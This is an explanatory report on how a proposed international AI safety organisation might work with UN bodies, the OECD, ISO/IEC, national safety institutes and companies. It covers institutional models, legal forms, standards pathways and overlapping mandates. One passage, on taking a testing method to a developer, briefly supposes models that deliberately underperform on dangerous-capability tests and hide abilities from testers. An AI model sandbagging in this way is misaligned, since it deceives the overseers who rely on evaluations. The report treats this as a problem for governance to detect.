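# Cooperation between an international AI safety organisation and intergovernmental bodies, research institutes and industry

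## What would an international AI safety organisation do, and who does parts of the work now?

An international AI safety organisation is a proposed body, shared by several states, that would research, test or set standards for the safety and alignment of advanced AI. No such organisation existed in December 2026, but by then the leaders of more than twenty countries had asked states to consider founding one. Proposals range from a panel of scientists who write a yearly assessment to an inspectorate with the right to enter data centres. Whatever its form, the organisation would at first lack most of what it needs, because states hold the legal powers and a handful of companies hold the models, much of the computing power and many of the researchers. Most of what it could achieve would therefore depend on its partners.

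Alignment means making AI systems reliably act as intended, including when they are more capable than the people who oversee them. It is part of AI safety, which *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides into technical safety and process safety. Technical safety covers why a model behaves as it does, whether it stays reliable in adverse conditions, and whether its design produces the results its makers wanted. The last of these is the closest to alignment. Process safety covers how people build, monitor and document models. Technical safety calls for something like a laboratory and process safety for something closer to a regulator, and proposals differ considerably in which of the two they describe.

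Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but where the frontier lies is less settled. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, draws the line by the computing power used to train a model, and reports that 10^26 operations had emerged as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a regulator who wants to act earlier needs something measurable in advance. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based organisation with Chinese and foreign contributors, defines the frontier by capability, sets no threshold, and includes the agents that companies build on top of models. The definition an international body chooses determines which developers fall under its remit. A compute threshold is easier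 to check, but it would miss a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can exploit software flaws or whether it stops when a person tells it to. An intergovernmental body is an organisation or forum whose members are states. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) uses a similarly broad notion that includes formal organisations with a founding treaty (such as the World Health Organization), small secretariats that look after a single treaty, and informal groups (such as the G7). A body's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that its members have formally given it. Mandates can be narrow. For example, the General Assembly limited the mandate of the UN's scientific panel on AI to non-military AI.

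### Proposed functions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international institutions might need to perform. Four concern science and technology: doing or supporting safety research, building agreement among experts about risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and spreading access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping states put them into practice, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as advanced chips. The paper groups these functions into four model institutions, all with precedents outside AI.

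The Commission on Frontier AI proposed by Ho and colleagues would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments. Experts disagree widely about what advanced AI will do, and some risks may call for action before they materialise, so an agreed account of the evidence could help governments act together. But the IPCC has a mature science to draw on. One recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 states and was based on 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison in 2023, and Ho and colleagues worried that this would give political interests more influence. They also thought that a membership broad enough for every region to trust the commission might make it harder to reach a meaningful consensus.

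An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards for the most advanced models, help national regulators apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring can be more or less intrusive. Under the Paris climate agreement, states report on themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) checks whether states have adopted good regulations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and a rough AI counterpart would be inspecting large data centres. It is harder to get states to agree to more intrusive monitoring. Standards may also lag behind the models they cover, because international standard-setting tends to be slow and a frontier model can be out of date within a year.

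States also need a reason to take part. Many follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, without being full members, because they think doing so is in their interest. In aviation, states apply more direct pressure by closing their airspace to flights from places that lack ICAO certification. Ho and colleagues suggest that access to AI technology or computing power could be a similar incentive.

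The proposed Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or builds advanced AI and makes it available to countries that the market serves badly. It is based on Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which pools money and negotiates bulk contracts with drug makers. It's unclear how far the comparison holds, because a vaccine is hard to turn into a weapon, while a general-purpose model that is good enough to protect critical infrastructure is probably good enough to attack it. Access alone also does little for a country that lacks the power supply, training and local firms to use a model.

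The fourth institution, an AI Safety Project, comes closest to an international alignment laboratory. Modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, it would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power, engineers and access to companies' models. Ho and colleagues raise two doubts. First, safety research may go better alongside the people who build the models, so hiring the best researchers away could leave companies less safe, though joint appointments might reduce this problem. Second, companies guard their models closely, and an outsider with deep access could copy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or work out how to rebuild the system. How much this second problem matters depends on the research. Evaluation and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, require only the ability to send the model queries from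 outside. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, requires the weights, though an older, less sensitive model is often enough.

Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, both companies that a governance body would have to oversee. These affiliations don't discredit the inventory, but they may bear on the paper's design for the Safety Project, which would get access to models through agreements with developers rather than a legal duty.

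A broader review by Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models. Three of the models (scientific consensus, joint research and the sharing of benefits) each correspond roughly to one of the institutions above. Two more split the work of the governance body into coordinating national policies and enforcing restrictions. The last two are forums for political agreement and emergency response. One emergency-response proposal is to issue warnings about dangerous AI systems, similar to Interpol's red notices. Maas and Villalobos point out that such warnings would come only after someone has put the dangerous system to use, when countermeasures may be too slow.

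A particularly large share of the proposals concern enforcement, and many of these ask for an "IAEA for AI". In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The most ambitious proposals would give one international facility a monopoly on the most advanced research. Belfield's proposal is more moderate and more developed. It calls for an International AI Agency that would both promote research and shared benefits and monitor safeguards. The agency would grow out of the existing cooperation among national safety institutes. A companion agreement would let only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced chips.

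The nuclear precedent is less encouraging than the slogan suggests, because the IAEA took decades to develop. States founded it in 1957, it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a leading role in 1968, and it gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. Belfield accepts that the institutions he proposes could take years or decades, and argues that they can develop in small steps. This seems a reasonable answer to whether they are feasible, but it leaves open what happens if the risks arrive before the institutions are ready.

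Maas and Villalobos also caution more generally in their review that states have recently preferred extending existing institutions and signing non-binding agreements to founding new organisations by treaty. Much of what states have built for AI since the review fits this pattern. The UN's new panel and forum are based on a General Assembly resolution, and the group of national safety institutes began with a statement of intent. The main exception is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has a founding treaty.

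### Who does parts of the work now

The closest thing to an international testing body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which joins government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, the Network completed its first guidance document for outside evaluators in July 2026. Its members have also run joint tests. The Network's founding *Mission Statement* (2024), issued under its earlier name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the members as technical organisations. They can compare methods and agree on good practice, but their guidance does not bind companies.

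The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) does much of what Ho and colleagues wanted from a commission. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the General Assembly appointed its forty experts in February 2026 to produce an annual assessment of existing research. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two elected co-chairs, co-wrote the 2023 paper with Ho. The panel sets no rules, and the UN does not review its findings, though there is some dispute about how independent it is.

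The panel reports to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states discuss AI policy with companies, academics and civil society. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and has no regulatory or enforcement powers.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, publishes AI principles, tracks national policies and keeps a database of AI incidents. The Global Partnership on AI, which works alongside the OECD, has produced expert reports on responsible AI. France and Canada conceived the partnership in 2018 as an AI counterpart to the IPCC. The World Internet Conference counts about 2,700 entries in the OECD's incident database for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The entries are media reports that software sorts, so the rise may partly reflect more press coverage.

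Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, lend staff to the UN Scientific Panel's secretariat. The ITU also runs AI for Good, an initiative that Ho and colleagues count among the early efforts to build consensus on AI's opportunities. UNESCO, which deals with education, science and culture, has drafted non-binding declarations on new technology, including one on the human genome in 1997.

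The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards, including some for AI. Ho and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023 and found little support for putting these standards into practice, and little oversight or certification. Standards work does have the political advantage that American and Chinese experts readily collaborate on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones, according to research by von Ingersleben cited by Maas and Villalobos.

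Twenty-nine states founded WAICO in Shanghai in July 2026. It aims to promote cooperation on AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI among WAICO's main functions. WAICO was still getting started in November 2026.

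None of these bodies combines research, testing and authority. The Network has testers but no power over developers. The UN Scientific Panel has a mandate from the whole General Assembly but relies on research published by others. ISO and IEC write standards but leave others to apply them. WAICO has a treaty but almost no track record.

National governments don't yet fill the gap either. The World Internet Conference used public information up to the end of August 2026 to assess how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks. Most had done relatively well at setting up institutions and less well at technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Public documents are an imperfect guide to what a government can do, and the Conference warns against using its sample as a ranking. Still,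 the weak areas are much the same as those an international organisation would hope to cover.

### What the organisation would lack

Ho and colleagues describe most of the shortages below as obstacles to at least one of their four institutions. For each shortage, the partners are those who control the resource today.

| Function | What the organisation would lack by itself | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
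| Building expert consensus | Scientists; data that companies keep private | Universities and research institutes; companies |
| Safety and alignment research | Model access, computing power, researchers, long-term money | Companies; universities; states |
| Evaluating models | Access to unreleased models; skilled testers | Companies; national institutes in the Network |
| Setting standards and helping states apply them | Participating states; technical drafters; money for support | Intergovernmental bodies; ISO and IEC; national regulators |
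| Monitoring compliance | A legal right to inspect; entry to data centres | States; data centre owners |
| Spreading access to AI | Models, money, local infrastructure | Companies; development agencies; recipient governments |
| Developing frontier AI | Chips, capital, engineers | Companies; the richest states |
| Controlling inputs | Power over exports of chips and chipmaking equipment | States in the chip supply chain |

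Only states can make rules legally binding, but they need not hand all of that power to the organisation. Maas and Villalobos describe a proposal by Trager and others in which an international body would certify countries and national regulators would deal with companies. Countries without a certificate would face trade barriers. The body would need to do less than an IAEA-style inspectorate, and foreigners would see fewer industrial secrets. The proposal depends on enough countries with large markets being willing to shut out uncertified countries.

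Belfield estimated in 2024 that the data centre for a frontier training run in 2030 might draw five gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply, after cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. If that's roughly right, an organisation that wanted to train its own frontier models would need the budget of a major state. The estimate assumes that progress will keep coming largely from more computing power, and Belfield notes that better algorithms would weaken the case. Safety research and evaluation are much cheaper than frontier training, so the organisation could do useful work in both without owning a data centre of this size.

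States could fund the organisation, as they fund CERN. Maas and Villalobos report a proposal by the researcher Rumman Chowdhury that every company that makes or uses generative AI contribute, with no conditions attached, to a body that could order changes to the companies' models or halt their use. Companies have more money than most international organisations, but it's not obvious why they would pay unless governments made them.

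Scientists are scarce, but the organisation would not have to employ all those it relies on. The UN Scientific Panel already draws on outside experts who serve in a personal capacity, and universities could do research on the organisation's behalf. Alignment work on current models is harder to arrange because researchers also need access to the models. As of late 2024, even governments relied heavily on companies' goodwill for this access. CSIS reported that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with the US safety institute on testing, and described the arrangement as dependent on their willingness. An international organisation without a state's powers behind it would presumably have less leverage in negotiating access.

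## How could it work through existing intergovernmental bodies?

States can grant authority to an organisation that has no legal powers. Political scientists call this delegation. The organisation can also persuade bodies that already have authority, staff or standing to work towards the same goal, an approach known as orchestration. Most partnerships mix the two, and their legal basis can range from a statement of intent to a merger agreement.

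### Delegation and orchestration

*Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority. A principal, usually one or more states, empowers an agent to act on its behalf, pays it, monitors it and can take the authority back. For example, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty delegate compliance checks to the IAEA. In orchestration, nobody can give orders, so an orchestrator looks for an intermediary that already shares its goal and supports it with money, staff, guidance or public endorsement. The intermediary then tries to influence the targets, which are the states or companies whose behaviour the orchestrator wants to change. For an AI safety organisation, the intermediaries might be national safety institutes and standards committees, and the targets would be developers.

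*Orchestration* (2015) distinguishes both methods from collaboration, in which a body deals with its targets directly but cannot compel them. The voluntary testing agreements between national institutes and AI companies are mostly collaboration in this sense.

Delegation and orchestration tend to fail differently. A principal can discipline its agent, so it can choose the most capable one, and the main danger is that the agent neglects the job. From the 1980s, many towns hired private firms to run their water supply, found that the firms persistently underinvested in maintenance, and later took the service back. An orchestrator has to choose partners for their motives, so it may end up with partners that lack the ability to do the job. Abbott and colleagues give the example of foreign donors in post-war Kosovo, who supported multi-ethnic groups that sincerely wanted reconciliation. These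 groups achieved little because people on both sides of the ethnic divide despised them for staying neutral.

Abbott and colleagues expect international organisations to orchestrate more than national governments do, because they have narrow mandates, little money and member states that watch them closely. Orchestration also attracts less attention from those who could veto it. For example, some states wanted to keep a monopoly on reporting outbreaks of infectious disease, but the World Health Organization (WHO) supported new internet-based networks that spread the information anyway. States approved the networks after they proved useful during the SARS epidemic. The choice between delegation and orchestration also depends on the supply of partners. If there are many, both can work. If there are few, a principal can't credibly threaten to replace its agent, so formal delegation becomes orchestration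 in practice. This is why governments rarely cancel contracts for late and overpriced weapons. Few bodies can test frontier models well, so states that delegated testing might have the same problem.

The choice between delegation and orchestration also depends on the task. Voluntary partners are unlikely to accept large losses on someone else's behalf, so Abbott and colleagues recommend delegation for tasks that involve such losses. Halting the release of a valuable model would be one. Even by publishing a damaging test result, a national institute could lose access to a company's next model. But tight control can undermine work that depends on independence. States accept IAEA inspectors partly because no single government appears to direct them. An AI inspectorate would therefore need formal authority from states and considerable freedom in using it. Shared test methods and research could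 probably spread through orchestration alone.

Abbott and colleagues support these expectations with illustrations, which are weaker evidence than a systematic test. *WHO orchestrates?* (Hanrieder, 2015) offers a closer comparison, examining two areas of the WHO's work. The WHO orchestrated successfully in disease surveillance, where other bodies treated it as the central organisation. In health assistance to poorer countries, it was one organisation among many and its attempts increasingly failed, while states used project-specific contracts to tighten their control over it. A new AI organisation would start closer to the second position. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report found that more than 40 types of AI governance instrument already exist, most of them voluntary.

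Orchestration can also become merely symbolic, with partners lending their names but doing little. Abbott and colleagues respond that it should often be compared with no governance at all, because delegation isn't always available. This is reasonable for a body starting from nothing, but a weak arrangement could give governments an excuse not to build a stronger one.

### Legal forms, from loosest to tightest

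A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do and normally creates no legal duty. The British and American governments signed one for their AI safety institutes in April 2024. They intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and to explore exchanging staff. By the end of the year the institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The lack of legal force didn't prevent this useful work, but it also left either government free to withdraw. A memorandum suits an organisation that has methods and staff to share but no treaty yet.

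Observer or liaison status lets an outside organisation take part in a body's work without voting. ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42, where only national standards bodies vote. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, which set the rules for this work, an organisation with "Category A" liaison status receives the committee's documents, attends its meetings and can nominate experts to the working groups that draft the standards. It must contribute to the technical work, and the committee regularly reviews whether it does. The OECD has liaison status with SC 42. A Category A liaison can also propose an existing standard for a fast track, which skips the drafting stages and goes straight to a vote by national bodies. For an organisation that already has a finished evaluation method, this could be more useful than taking part in meetings and drafting.

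A relationship agreement sets out how two international organisations divide their work and consult each other. The UN and the IAEA concluded one in 1957. The UN recognised the IAEA as an autonomous organisation responsible for international activities on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The IAEA agreed to report to each regular session of the General Assembly, to notify the Security Council when matters within the Council's competence arose, and to report states that broke their safeguards commitments. It must consider any UN resolution that concerns it and, on request, report what it did in response, but it doesn't have to comply. Each organisation may send non-voting representatives to the other's meetings.

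For a body that can inspect but not punish, the right to report to the Security Council is the most valuable part of the agreement, but its effect depends on the Council. In April 1993 the IAEA's board reported North Korea for breaking its safeguards agreement. The Council called on North Korea to comply the next month, but imposed its first sanctions only in 2006, the year of the country's first nuclear test. If an AI organisation had the same right, any of the Council's five permanent members could veto action on its reports, and most frontier developers are based in two of those states.

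The agreement took effect in November 1957, less than four months after the IAEA's founding statute did. The statute itself took effect more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953. The IAEA concluded a similar agreement with the WHO in 1959, which proved more contentious.

Two organisations can go further by setting up a commission for which they share responsibility. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the WHO set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in the early 1960s to write international food standards that protect consumers' health and ensure fair trade. Any member of either organisation can join, and more than 180 countries have. Under its statutes, the Commission reports to both organisations and they share the cost of its central budget, while governments that host its technical committees pay for those committees. FAO and WHO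 also convene separate panels of scientists to assess risks such as pesticide residues, and the Commission's member governments then decide what limits to set.

This split between science and decisions might suit AI. The UN Scientific Panel or the Network could assess a risk, and a commission of governments could decide how much of it to accept. Joint ownership also avoids an argument over which parent organisation is in charge, but the commission has to answer to both. The ITU and the OECD might jointly own an AI commission, for example. The ITU would bring nearly universal membership and the OECD more experience of AI policy, but their members would first have to agree that they want the same commission.

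The closest form of cooperation is a merger. The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 with a secretariat hosted by the OECD, and in July 2024 the two announced that they would combine their AI work in a single partnership of 44 countries. The terms gave the six countries outside the OECD, among them India, Brazil and Senegal, equal standing with all OECD members without requiring them to join the OECD. The terms also made the OECD's AI principles the common basis. The Global Partnership gave up the chance to develop in its own direction as a separate organisation.

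Hosting is a less drastic option, and that merger began as a hosting arrangement. *Safer together*, a commentary from the policy group The Future Society, considered hosting for the Network shortly before the Network first met in November 2024. It compared a secretariat that rotates among members, one fixed in a single country, and one based at an organisation such as the UN or the OECD. A rotating secretariat shares influence but loses experience at each handover, and a fixed national one is stable but may look biased. An international host would bring credibility, legal immunities and a way to share costs in proportion to national income. But its procedures could slow the response to new risks, its wider membership could draw attention away from frontier models, and companies might find it harder to share models with it. This last problem seems particularly serious for a testing body. The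 commentary gives no figures for any of these effects.

### How Codex standards gained force

For its first three decades, Codex had no way to make governments follow its standards. Governments could notify Codex that they accepted a standard, in full or with exceptions, but many never did. That changed on 1 January 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) came into being and its agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which covers food safety rules, took effect.

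Article 3 of the agreement requires WTO members to base their food safety measures on international standards where these exist, and an annex names Codex as the source of those standards. If a country's rule conforms to a Codex standard, the WTO presumes the rule is lawful. A country may set a stricter rule, but it needs a scientific justification, and an exporting country can challenge the rule before a WTO panel. Codex standards are still formally voluntary, but a country that ignores one now risks a trade dispute.

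The best-known test was the European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In July 1995 Codex adopted standards for several of these hormones by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Canada then challenged the ban. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that countries need not copy Codex standards exactly, but it found against Europe because no adequate risk assessment supported the ban. Europe kept the ban, and in 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to impose retaliatory tariffs on about $117 million of European trade a year. The link to the WTO therefore gave Codex standards weight, but it did not force a determined and wealthy party to change its law.

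It also made decisions at Codex more contentious. Governments and companies had more reason to fight over a standard that could decide a trade dispute, and company staff sit in many national delegations. In 2012 the Commission approved residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67. Decisions at an AI standards body would probably become more contentious too if its standards gained similar force.

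Some of the trade law needed for AI already exists. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their technical regulations on products on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. Unlike the WTO's food safety agreement, it doesn't name the bodies that write the standards, but it defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. An AI organisation limited to like-minded states would probably not qualify, and would need to pass its methods to a more open body such as ISO.

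There are two further limits. The agreement covers goods, but customers mostly use frontier models as a service over the internet, and WTO rules on standards for services are weaker. The Appellate Body also lost its quorum in December 2019, so losing governments could block a final ruling by appealing to a body that could not hear the case. Codex gained its force from a trade system that was much stronger in the 1990s than it is now, so the precedent may be hard to repeat.

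### One method's path to a developer

If the organisation's members wanted a common method for detecting whether a model deliberately performs badly on tests of dangerous abilities, they would first have to agree on one. If the organisation resembled the Network, government institutes would decide by consensus. The Network took about 20 months from its first meeting to its first guidance document for outside evaluators. Ten members with different laws and different companies to deal with will find it easier to agree on good practice than on a threshold at which a model fails, so the threshold might be the first thing they drop.

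The method would then go to SC 42, where national standards bodies decide. An ISO draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. ISO standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication, though the fast track can cut this considerably. Test questions have to stay secret because a developer could train a model on them, but anyone can buy a published standard. The standard could therefore describe how to build and run the test but not include the questions. Standards committees are also used to writing rules for organisations. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, lets an auditor certify that a company has a sound system for managing AI, but the certificate is not evidence that any particular model behaves safely.

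Next, a government has to give the standard legal effect. In the European Union, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards, and the European Commission decides whether to recognise them. The Commission requested the first set in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The drafters missed the deadline, and the delay was one reason the EU later postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) puts the postponement at 16 months.

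International standards don't always fit the law they are supposed to support. European drafters wrote their own quality-management standard for the EU's AI Act instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001, partly because the ISO standard focuses on risks to the organisation that uses it, while the Act focuses on risks to people's health, safety and rights. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the session on safe AI at the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026, records a related problem described by Syed Ahmed of the IT company Infosys. Infosys had tried to use an AI model to match the requirements of different rulebooks. In Ahmed's account, "transparency" in ISO standards means that a model's decisions can be explained, while in the Act it means providing evidence such as system logs, although the two uses appeared much the same. He concluded that someone has to match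 the rules control by control.

Some legal routes are quicker. The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, so a new method could gain legal force without a new law. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for these developers, which took about nine months from the first plenary to publication in July 2025. In the United States, federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards where practical under a 1995 law, and an agency can write such a standard into its contracts. However, these contracts cover only what the government buys, so a company could sell a tested version to federal customers and a different one to everyone else.

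Finally, the developer has to run the test, or let someone else run it. In the EU, the developer evaluates its own model, and the Commission can demand information, examine the model and impose fines. The American arrangement is voluntary. Tanner and colleagues report that an executive order of June 2026 set up a framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order doesn't require a licence or mention testing. A test that takes six weeks would not fit into that period. A tester who spends little time trying to draw out a hidden ability is also less likely to find it, so two developers could follow the same standard and produce results that aren't comparable.

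At these speeds, it would take roughly five to six years to get from the first meeting to a legal requirement where a suitable law already exists. It would take longer where legislators have to write one, since the AI Act alone took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN Scientific Panel found that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, it would double more than eight times in five years, so a test designed at the start would almost certainly be obsolete by the end.

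One solution would be to put only the stable parts of the method into the standard, such as who may test, what access they need and how they report, and let the organisation update the tests. Legislators may object, because the content of a legal duty would change without their approval. Another solution is mutual recognition, in which institutes accept each other's results. *Safer together* suggests this for the Network, partly to spare developers repeated tests. Mutual recognition would bypass the standards committee, but each government would have to trust tests carried out under another's authority.

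### What the UN Global Dialogue concluded

The UN Global Dialogue might be a natural place to link these bodies. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first meeting, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One of the meeting's four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the session on that theme with Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society.

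The two closed the session with their own summaries, which are not commitments by states. They said that safety rules too often lack evidence, that countries need a shared baseline built from existing commitments, and that rules should be compatible across borders without becoming identical. They also called for independent testing, disclosure by companies and shared reporting of incidents. Finlay had opened the session by asking for links between the UN Scientific Panel, other scientific reports and the Network.

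Costa Rica made the most concrete proposal, which it called "minimal viable interoperability". Before the 2027 meeting, countries would develop shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and methods for evaluating models in many languages. They would also start to work towards mutual recognition of tests and audits. Shared terms and compatible documents would make the path described above easier and require less trust than a common inspectorate. Chatham House regards them as technical steps that countries could take despite rising geopolitical tension. The choice of risk categories could still become political if it determined which companies faced stricter rules.

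The official outcome included less of this. The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office (UN ODET), lists the four areas where they saw convergence: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation among governments and others. The fourth includes making approaches to governance compatible, but none is specifically about testing frontier models. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs also noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

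This outcome is consistent with what governments said they wanted. In the consultations before the meeting, governments ranked help with building capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reviewed participants' statements and found very little about a forum to stop AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. The recurring theme was access to the technology. An organisation that wanted the support of the UN's broad membership would probably have to offer something on access as well as safety.

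The Dialogue does not appear to have created a formal channel for technical bodies. The UN Scientific Panel reports to the Dialogue but has no part in its negotiations. Other bodies could submit papers and speak. The OECD (2026), for example, made a written submission on the meeting's themes and structure. In September, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora complained in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) that scientists and diplomats were working on separate tracks with no structured way to talk to each other. They asked for a formal channel from the panel into the negotiations before the next meeting. They had led the session on safe AI, so they would presumably have known if the Dialogue had already created one.

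The meeting discussed a form of orchestration on its final afternoon, in a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to which the thematic sessions reported. Chatham House uses the phrase for a wider proposal to connect existing initiatives without creating a regulator above them. It expects this to help countries outside the US–China rivalry make their rules compatible, but not to constrain the US or China. The UN also needs to connect its own agencies better. A UNESCO official said at the meeting that only 87 of 623 UN initiatives to build AI capacity involved more than one UN body, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

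The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a more demanding task. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a UN review of its digital policy in September 2027, the Center on International Cooperation reports. The consultations are an opportunity to propose a standing role for the Network or a future organisation. There may not be many more, because the General Assembly has so far authorised the Dialogue to meet only once more, as Tanner and colleagues note.

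## What happens when mandates overlap?

The UN, the OECD, the Network and ISO all work on how to assess AI systems or compare the rules for them, and none of them can overrule the others. Political scientists call this arrangement a regime complex. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term and defined it as a set of "partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions" that govern one subject.

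Five clusters of international agreements dealt with who may own seeds, plant extracts and plant genes. They included a 1961 treaty on the rights of plant breeders, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property and the 1992 biodiversity convention. For most of history anyone could use these resources. By the late 1990s, states treated wild plants as national property and increasingly let companies patent improved ones. This change came through separate negotiations in several forums, each with different members, and a deal in one did not bind the others. Negotiators often avoided open contradictions by writing broad rules that allowed several readings, and left the details to whoever applied them. AI bodies could easily do the same with a phrase such as "adequately tested".

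Overlap also allows forum shopping, which means choosing the body most likely to give the answer one wants. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) write in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that a government can do this by moving an issue to another body, leaving a body, creating a new one, or working in several at once so that they compete. When developing countries wanted the UN Conference on Trade and Development to deal with intellectual property, richer states pushed the issue first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO.

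The United States has backed most successful moves of this kind, but weaker players sometimes manage it too. Campaigners frustrated with slow UN arms talks took landmines to a separate process, which produced the Ottawa ban of 1997. In an early example from AI, American opposition blocked France and Canada's plan for an international panel on AI at the G7 in 2019, so the plan's supporters took it to the OECD.

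### One central body or several

Cihon and colleagues set out the case for a central AI body and the case against. A central body would have more authority. The WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental policy has no equivalent body, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. States agreed to phase them down only in 2016, at Kigali. Similarly, one AI body might encourage companies to publish model weights so that poorer countries can use them, while another treats publication as a hazard.

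A single body would also be easier to take part in. Hundreds of environmental agreements have their own meetings, reports and secretariats, and poorer states and civil society groups struggle to keep up with them all. Separate AI bodies would each need to hire machine-learning experts, who are scarce.

Central institutions, however, tend to be slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. This comparison exaggerates the effect of having more countries, because the later round also covered services, farming and intellectual property. But Cihon and colleagues argue that AI talks are likely to be slow too, because a few states hold most of the technology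 and companies know much more about it than most governments do.

A central body may also have to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators made much of the Paris climate agreement non-binding so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left. A central body's failure can also do more damage, because governments may be reluctant to try again after a public failure, and a body that survives but achieves little may block better efforts. Lobbyists would need to win over only one institution, though having many may not help much because large companies, unlike small organisations, can send people to every meeting.

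Cihon and colleagues did not firmly favour either side. They thought a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and recommended monitoring whether the existing bodies were contradicting each other, coordinating, and filling gaps. They wrote this in 2020, before most of the AI bodies described so far existed.

Something close to this monitoring has since happened. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding analysed 714 documents on AI that the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO published between 2016 and March 2024, using ChatGPT to help identify themes. They found that the four organisations' approaches complemented each other more than they conflicted. This is mildly reassuring, but official documents are unlikely to reveal much conflict, because they tend to use the same agreeable language about trust and human rights, and organisations rarely publish their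 disputes over budgets. About half of the documents also came from the OECD.

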